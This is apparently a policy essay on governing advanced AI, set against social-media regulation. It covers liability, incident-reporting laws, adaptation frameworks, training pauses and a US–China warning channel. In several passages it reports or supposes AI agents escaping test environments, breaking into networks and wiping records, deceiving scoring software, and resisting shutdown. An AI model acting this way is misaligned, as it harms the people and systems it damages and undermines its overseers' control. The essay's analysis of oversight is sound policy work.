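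Product liability lets people hurt by a defective product sue its maker, often by showing that a safer design was available. This rule carries over well to chatbots. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules also treat software as a product. Only individuals can claim under them, so a company whose network was damaged by an AI agent would need another legal route.

Liability also works badly for very large disasters because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $100 million. A $500 million safeguard that removed the risk would prevent twice its cost in expected damage, but the company would save money by not buying it. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if insurers were willing to cover the risk.

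### Whistleblowers and age checks

The three main American proposals for protecting AI whistleblowers that became law or nearly did, in California, Illinois and Utah, are based on the assumption that an employee knows something the public doesn't. Wilson Sonsini notes that employees in California can sue over retaliation. Illinois also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

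These laws are narrow. California removed protection for contractors from its bill. Illinois's special protection covers only employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report a violation of the act or a danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer on another team who noticed strange network traffic would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Employees also can't report an incident that the company hasn't noticed, as happened at first with the attack on Hugging Face.

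Age checks carry over to chatbots used by children, and so do the problems Australia has had with them on platforms. Schruers adds that some American laws require companies to verify ages but restrict the personal information they need to do it. For advanced AI more generally, the useful part of the idea is checking who gets access to a dangerous ability. A developer can limit access to a model that is good at hacking to approved security firms. That reduces misuse, but it can't restrain a model that acts without a user, and it fails once anyone can download the weights.

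### Lessons from content moderation

Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, think AI companies should learn from how platforms decide which posts to remove. Meta publishes about 80 pages of rules for its platforms, but its use policy for Meta AI was just over three pages long, and OpenAI's guidelines were little more than 1,000 words. Carozza and Nossel want chatbot users to be able to challenge false or harmful answers, get a reply, and reach a human in severe cases. They also want companies to bring in people who know the place and the language during wars and disasters.

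Myanmar, where Facebook had too little local knowledge, offers strong evidence for that last proposal. The appeals process would also help someone like the Minnesota solar contractor who is suing Google over false claims its AI made about his business. Both writers sit on Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, so they have an interest in presenting such outside review as a success. They also praise Meta for accepting it.

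It is also technically harder to remove a false statement from a model than to delete a post, because the statement has no single location and the model may produce it again in different words. Carozza and Nossel recognise this and say that bots must not regenerate removed material, but developers can't yet guarantee that. Page counts are a poor guide too, since much of a chatbot's behaviour comes from training. Moderation also deals with words, so it could miss an agent that wipes a database without saying anything offensive.

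### An accident before release

Suppose a company with $5 billion in revenue is training a model in 2028, when all the state rules will be in force. Staff give the model a practice network to attack, but it escapes, breaks into a firm that supplies hospitals and wipes the firm's order records. Repairs cost $40 million. Nobody is hurt, and nobody outside the company has used the model.

| Platform rule | Would it have applied? | Reason |
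|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | No | The Digital Services Act covers online services, and the model wasn't part of one |
| Independent audit | No | The audit checks a platform's duties under the same act |
| Researcher access | No | Researchers can ask only about risks from very large platforms and search engines |
| Duty of care | No | Britain's duty covers services that people use |
| Product liability | Probably not | The developer hadn't put a product on the market |
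| Whistleblower protection | Perhaps | General employment law might protect someone who reported the break-in |
| Age checks | No | The model had no users |

The supplier could still sue for negligence under ordinary law. It would first have to find out whose model was responsible, then show that the developer had been careless.

The AI rules do somewhat better. The AI Act excludes testing and development before a model reaches the market, but the Commission's guidance treats the duties on systemic risk as beginning with training, so lawyers could argue either way. Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk includes development, so the company's framework and its quarterly summaries to the state should have covered the danger of a model getting around its controls.

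But the company probably wouldn't have to report the break-in to Illinois. The damage was far below $1 billion, and loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deceiving the developer can count without injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Even the attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified, because the agents seem to have been trying to deceive the scoring software more than their human overseers.

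New York's original bill was broader. According to Mondaq, the events it covered included a model acting without a user's request, if this suggested that the model could cause critical harm. California also narrowed its bill, so that some kinds of incident count only if they hurt someone. These changes spare developers from reporting trivial faults, but they also exclude the near misses from which regulators could learn most.

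The White House accord fits the example best. Its signatories promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. If the developer in the example had signed, it would have broken this promise, but nobody could have fined it.

### What AI needs that platforms did not

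Regulators have more reason to watch the development of advanced AI than they had with platforms. A ranking algorithm tested on old data can't hurt anyone, but an AI system could do harm while it is still being developed. Before a large training run, a developer could show an inspector that its test environment is properly isolated, that staff will see any alarm, and that someone has the authority to stop the run. During training, the developer could repeat tests for dangerous abilities at agreed points and pause if a result crossed a limit.

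The timing matters because models improve quickly. If the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual audits but only about 1.7-fold between quarterly reports. A government review in the month before release would come too late for the accident in the example. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would go further by requiring disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

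Inspectors could begin by checking isolation and alarms, which are ordinary computer security measures. Deciding which AI abilities are too dangerous is much harder, and a bad test could stop harmless work or make a dangerous system seem safe.

The model itself also needs protection. Stealing a platform's ranking software would give a rival a commercial advantage but not the platform's users, whereas a criminal or foreign army that stole a frontier model's weights would have the whole system, and the developer couldn't recall it. Illinois requires a company's framework to describe how it protects unreleased weights, but sets no minimum standard. In the text the senate passed, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A developer might therefore have no duty under that act to tell the state that another government had copied its best model.

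Reports also have to arrive faster than they did for social media. The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois is a good start, but the 72 hours begin only when the developer has enough facts to believe an incident has happened. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began. If the attack had counted as an incident and the 72 hours had started then, the report could have arrived as late as 11 days after the attack began, or 23 days under California's rule. Limiting how long a company may leave its test logs unread would shorten that delay more than a tighter reporting deadline would.

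Finally, countries need agreements with one another. A government can make a foreign platform follow its rules as a condition of access to users in that country. It has no such leverage over a foreign developer whose agents attack a local hospital during a test. At a minimum, countries could agree to define incidents the same way and warn each other about them. Limits on training would be harder to agree on because each country would want proof that the others were complying.

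American controls on AI chips show the difficulty. Lau and colleagues describe how Chinese developers rented restricted chips in overseas data centres, a loophole the US Commerce Department tried to close only in November 2026. Counting chips is also an imperfect check, since developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power, but it is easier than inspecting software because large data centres are hard to hide.

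### The case against strict rules

Opponents of strict rules have a serious argument that the rules would cost money immediately, while their benefit depends on forecasts that could be wrong. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

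That figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, most of which don't involve audits of frontier models. The loss when a shop delays buying a chatbot because of a privacy law is little evidence of what it costs Google to report an incident.

The concern about large firms is stronger. If compliance costs every company $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million but 0.02% for one earning $50 billion. The state laws exempt smaller companies from their heaviest duties, which protects start-ups but creates a sudden jump in duties at the threshold. Phasing in the duties would soften that jump. The accord creates a different danger, because six rich companies will write standards that their future competitors may have to meet.

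Delaying a model's release can also harm people. Suppose a new medical model would prevent 100 deaths a month. Holding it back for a month of checks is worthwhile only if the checks save at least 100 lives on average, for example by reducing the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people by 0.01 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a reduction with confidence. This is a good argument against requiring a long wait for every model, but a weak one against checks that run during training and delay release only if they find a problem.

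Belli answers the general complaint about regulation by saying that carmakers, drug companies and food producers face stricter rules than AI companies and have still prospered. This shows that an industry can survive them, but critics mainly worry that strict rules would keep newcomers out of AI. Drug companies, for example, are large and profitable partly because few newcomers can afford the trials.

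People also disagree about who should write the rules. Schruers wants one national standard because companies struggle with conflicting state laws. Frontier developers face less conflict than this suggests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as similar enough to form a national standard in practice. Federal officials have still resisted further state laws. A Utah bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

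The first version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), Lori Trahan, one of the two members of Congress who introduced it, now proposes a federal minimum. States could keep laws that protect people more, but federal law would override weaker ones. Companies would lose some of the uniformity they want, and courts would have to decide which law is more protective. But a state that found a flaw in the national rules could correct it without waiting for Congress, which left Section 230 largely unchanged for a quarter of a century.

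## Preparation beyond rules for companies

Rules for AI developers protect a hospital from cyberattacks only if the developers obey them. The rules do little to stop a criminal who runs a model that anyone can download, or a company in a country without such rules. A hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is safer whoever attacks it.

### Avoid, defend and remedy

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this kind of preparation adaptation. They divide the path from a new AI ability to its damage into five steps. Somebody develops the ability, other people gain access to it, someone uses it dangerously, this causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Rules for companies mostly act on development and access. Adaptation takes those as given and acts on the later steps:

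- Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or less attractive.
- Defence makes dangerous use less likely to succeed.
- Remedy limits the damage when it does succeed.

Bernardi and colleagues expect adaptation to matter more as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. If costs keep falling, a rule that covers every model above a fixed level of ability will eventually have to cover small firms and even individuals.

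Suppose a gang uses AI to find weak points in hospital networks, then locks the patient records and demands a ransom. Avoidance would include agreements between countries to track and prosecute such gangs, and better detection of intruders before they act. For defence, hospitals could use AI to find and fix the same weak points first, and warn each other about attacks. Remedies include backup power, rehearsed repairs and compensation that spreads the cost. Staff could also practise working from paper records.

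The three kinds of measure multiply:

days of disruption = attacks × chance of success × days lost per successful attack

Suppose a country's hospitals face 100 attacks a year, 10% succeed, and each success causes 20 days of disruption, for a total of 200 days. If AI doubles both the number of attacks and their chance of success, the total rises to 800. Halving the number of attacks, their chance of success, or the length of each disruption would reduce the total to 400. Halving all three would reduce it to 100, which is less than before AI. Real measures overlap, so the gain would be smaller.

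The framework is useful for listing options but doesn't rank them, and Bernardi and colleagues don't say which are worth the money. It also suits some dangers better than others. Their remedy for AI systems that make harmful decisions in government or business is to remove the systems, much as competition authorities break up a monopoly. That works only while people can still remove them, so for a system that can resist shutdown, nearly all the useful work has to be done earlier.

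### Measuring how ready a country is

In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose a way to check a country's readiness for AI-assisted attacks. They sort publicly available indicators into three groups.

| Group | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability (conditions that make harm more likely or worse) | Reliance on online services; past attacks | Hospital beds; infant mortality; terrorist groups |
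| Coping capacity (means of responding at once) | Number of security specialists; how fast organisations install fixes | Stockpiles of medicines; trained emergency staff |
| Adaptive capacity (longer-term policies) | Training of new specialists; security standards | Screening of DNA orders; emergency planning |

One assessment of this kind of preparation looked at Australia, which had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Australia didn't require companies that sell custom-made DNA to screen customers' orders. An international index put the country in its top tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Scores on the index probably depend more on having a policy than on following it.

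Gandhi and colleagues gave Australia no overall score. They had no standard for what counts as enough and no figures from other countries for comparison. Some of the indicators are also weak. For example, the number of security specialists comes from counting developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and one entry appears to be a B-minus awarded by Claude.

Nobody has yet tested whether countries that do well on these indicators suffer less harm. Much of the Australian health data comes from the Global Health Security Index, which ranked the United States first for preparedness in 2019, before Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans. The framework also leaves out loss of control, because researchers haven't defined it clearly enough to measure a society's readiness for it. For now, the framework is more useful as a checklist than for ranking countries.

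### What exists and what is missing

Some countries already have public institutes that test advanced AI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the growth of AI models' hacking ability closely enough to give useful warning, but a warning helps only if someone acts on it. When AISI reports that a model can take over a simulated company network, somebody has to tell hospitals which of their systems are at risk and pay to fix them.

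Many governments have emergency plans for cyberattacks and epidemics. Australia, for example, has a cyber response plan and a cyber centre that operates around the clock. Such plans may not cover some problems that AI incidents raise, such as identifying whose system is involved. In September the research group Transluce described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. The attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but Transluce couldn't confidently attribute them to OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A plan for AI incidents would need a contact at every large developer who can be reached at night, an official with the power to order a shutdown, and a way to preserve the agents' records. Governments and developers could rehearse all this in a day. Research on emergency responses to loss of control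 is still at an early stage, according to Gandhi and colleagues.

Cyber defence tools have improved, but there are too few people to apply them. Anthropic recently fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). If a rich software company with some of the best AI models had that many, an ordinary hospital can't expect its systems to be secure. AI can find a flaw in a scanner's software in minutes, but someone still has to test the fix and take the scanner out of use to install it.

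Screening DNA orders works no matter which AI model helped the customer, provided that all suppliers do it. Stockpiles and disease monitoring also help against natural epidemics, so they would be worth having even if fears about AI are wrong.

Monitoring of harms relies heavily on what people choose to publish. The OECD's monitor has collected over 17,000 incidents from news reports, and the AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, has over 1,600 reports. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tried a faster method, using a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model picked out 575,000 posts about harm from AI. Growing complaints included privacy and security breaches by AI agents, employers adopting AI too soon, and grief when a company discontinued an AI companion.

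The method is better at finding new kinds of harm than at counting them. Researchers checked 50 posts the model had selected and 50 it had rejected. Their results imply that 15 of the selected posts weren't about AI harm and that one of the rejected posts was. At that rate, the model would have missed about 100,000 relevant posts among the roughly five million it rejected. Reddit users are also younger, more male and more American than the public, and they can't complain about an agent whose actions nobody has noticed. A fuller system would let hospitals, schools and companies report problems directly, as doctors report the side effects of medicines.

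Unemployment benefits usually go to people who have lost a job, so they may not help a graduate who never gets a first job because companies use AI instead of hiring junior staff. The United States used to run a programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports, but it closed to new applicants in 2022. A similar programme for AI would require proof that AI caused a job loss, which is often impossible to get. Paid training for anyone out of work would not require this proof. Studies disagree about whether AI is reducing employment, so a government could also pass a law now that starts extra help automatically if youth unemployment reaches a set level.

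All this work needs trained people. A short course can teach an official to ask what an AI test measured and what it left out, but training researchers to design good tests takes years.

### Calls to slow down

More time would help with most of these preparations, and in 2026 AI companies began to create some. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after one of its unreleased models escaped a test environment. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it calls a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). KTVU reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

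In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and that more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller experiments continue, which makes up for some of the lost time.

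Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the difference to competition and investor pressure. Suppose a company finishes a model every 90 days and immediately uses it to help build the next. A 14-day wait would cut its output from about 4 models a year to 3.5, a 60-day wait to 2.4, and a 90-day wait to 2. The actual effect would be smaller, because staff can keep using the older model while they wait.

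OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want limits on how far AI can surpass people, with developers showing that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each threshold. They suggest setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a worse one that always gave it a tenth would have a perplexity of 10. OpenAI calls this its closest approximation of "model IQ" and has decided to publish its progress. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* traces the idea to a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,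 who called for shared measures of progress and of how well developers can monitor their models.

A shared measure would help, but perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is another proxy. Later training can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and a low score doesn't show what hundreds of agents could do together. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests.

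### The case against slowing down

Amodei thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI could do a lot of good. He also says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which limits what one of them can achieve by waiting. Suppose one company would reach a dangerous ability in June and its nearest rival in August. A six-week delay by the first company would gain the world six weeks, but a six-month delay would gain it only two months, because the rival would still get there in August, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Long delays therefore need an agreement or a law, and Amodei wants a law.

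President Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", his administration's preferred term for AI. Some politicians think the companies' proposals are too weak. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, wants Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence.

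A delay is also useful only if people use it to prepare. Anthropic can improve its security in six weeks, but a hospital can't replace its old computers in that time. So far, the companies' pauses have mainly helped the companies themselves prepare. The rest of society would need much longer delays, or have to start preparing without waiting for one.

### The US–China channel

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later he said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, but no written statement from the talks included that promise.

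The channel could matter most when an AI system causes damage that looks like a deliberate attack. If an American company's AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says both governments would first need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. The United States isn't ready, because its reporting duties come from a few state laws and cover few incidents.

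Rivalry will also limit what the two countries tell each other. A report that an agent broke into a network may reveal how it did so. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* notes that the United States tightened its controls on AI chips in the same week as the presidents' meeting. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. Even a channel that carried only brief warnings would be worth having, because it would take little to run and could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding.

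### Measures that help with both problems

| Measure | Use for social media | Use for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent technical staff in government | Check feeds and age checks | Test models and read agents' records |
| Legal access to company data | Study effects on users | Study incidents and failed tests |
| Whistleblower channels | Reveal research that a company plays down | Reveal warnings that managers dismiss |
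| Limits on teenagers' accounts | Reduce night-time and compulsive use | Help only with chatbots |
| DNA screening and hospital backups | None | Reduce the damage from attacks |
| Pauses in training | None | Give developers and governments time |

The measures in the first three rows are a good choice for a government that can't decide which problem is worse. An engineer who can work out why a feed shows a teenager diet videos could learn to work out why an AI agent left its test environment, but couldn't do both jobs at once. A data access law has to name what it covers, because a right to see posts and clicks wouldn't include AI test records.

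Whistleblowers could do more for AI safety than the late discovery of the Hugging Face break-in suggests. OpenAI's staff dismissed an early warning. An employee who disagreed could have told a regulator, if the law had protected them and the regulator had employed someone who could understand the report.

### Where public attention matters

Politicians need public support for anything that costs voters money or overrides powerful companies, such as aid for displaced workers, a legal right to company data, or any pause long enough to worry investors. Some preparation also depends directly on the public, since people who know that AI can imitate a relative's voice are harder to scam. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act against smoking after the danger was widely understood, so public knowledge isn't enough without institutions that can act on it.

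Much of the technical work can go ahead without public attention. Engineers can fix software, DNA suppliers can improve their screening, hospitals can rehearse a week without computers, and researchers can develop better tests. Publicity might slow some of this work if it turned a security standard into a partisan dispute. But work that few people notice is also easy to cut. AISI's planned budget fell this year, and few voters have probably heard about it.
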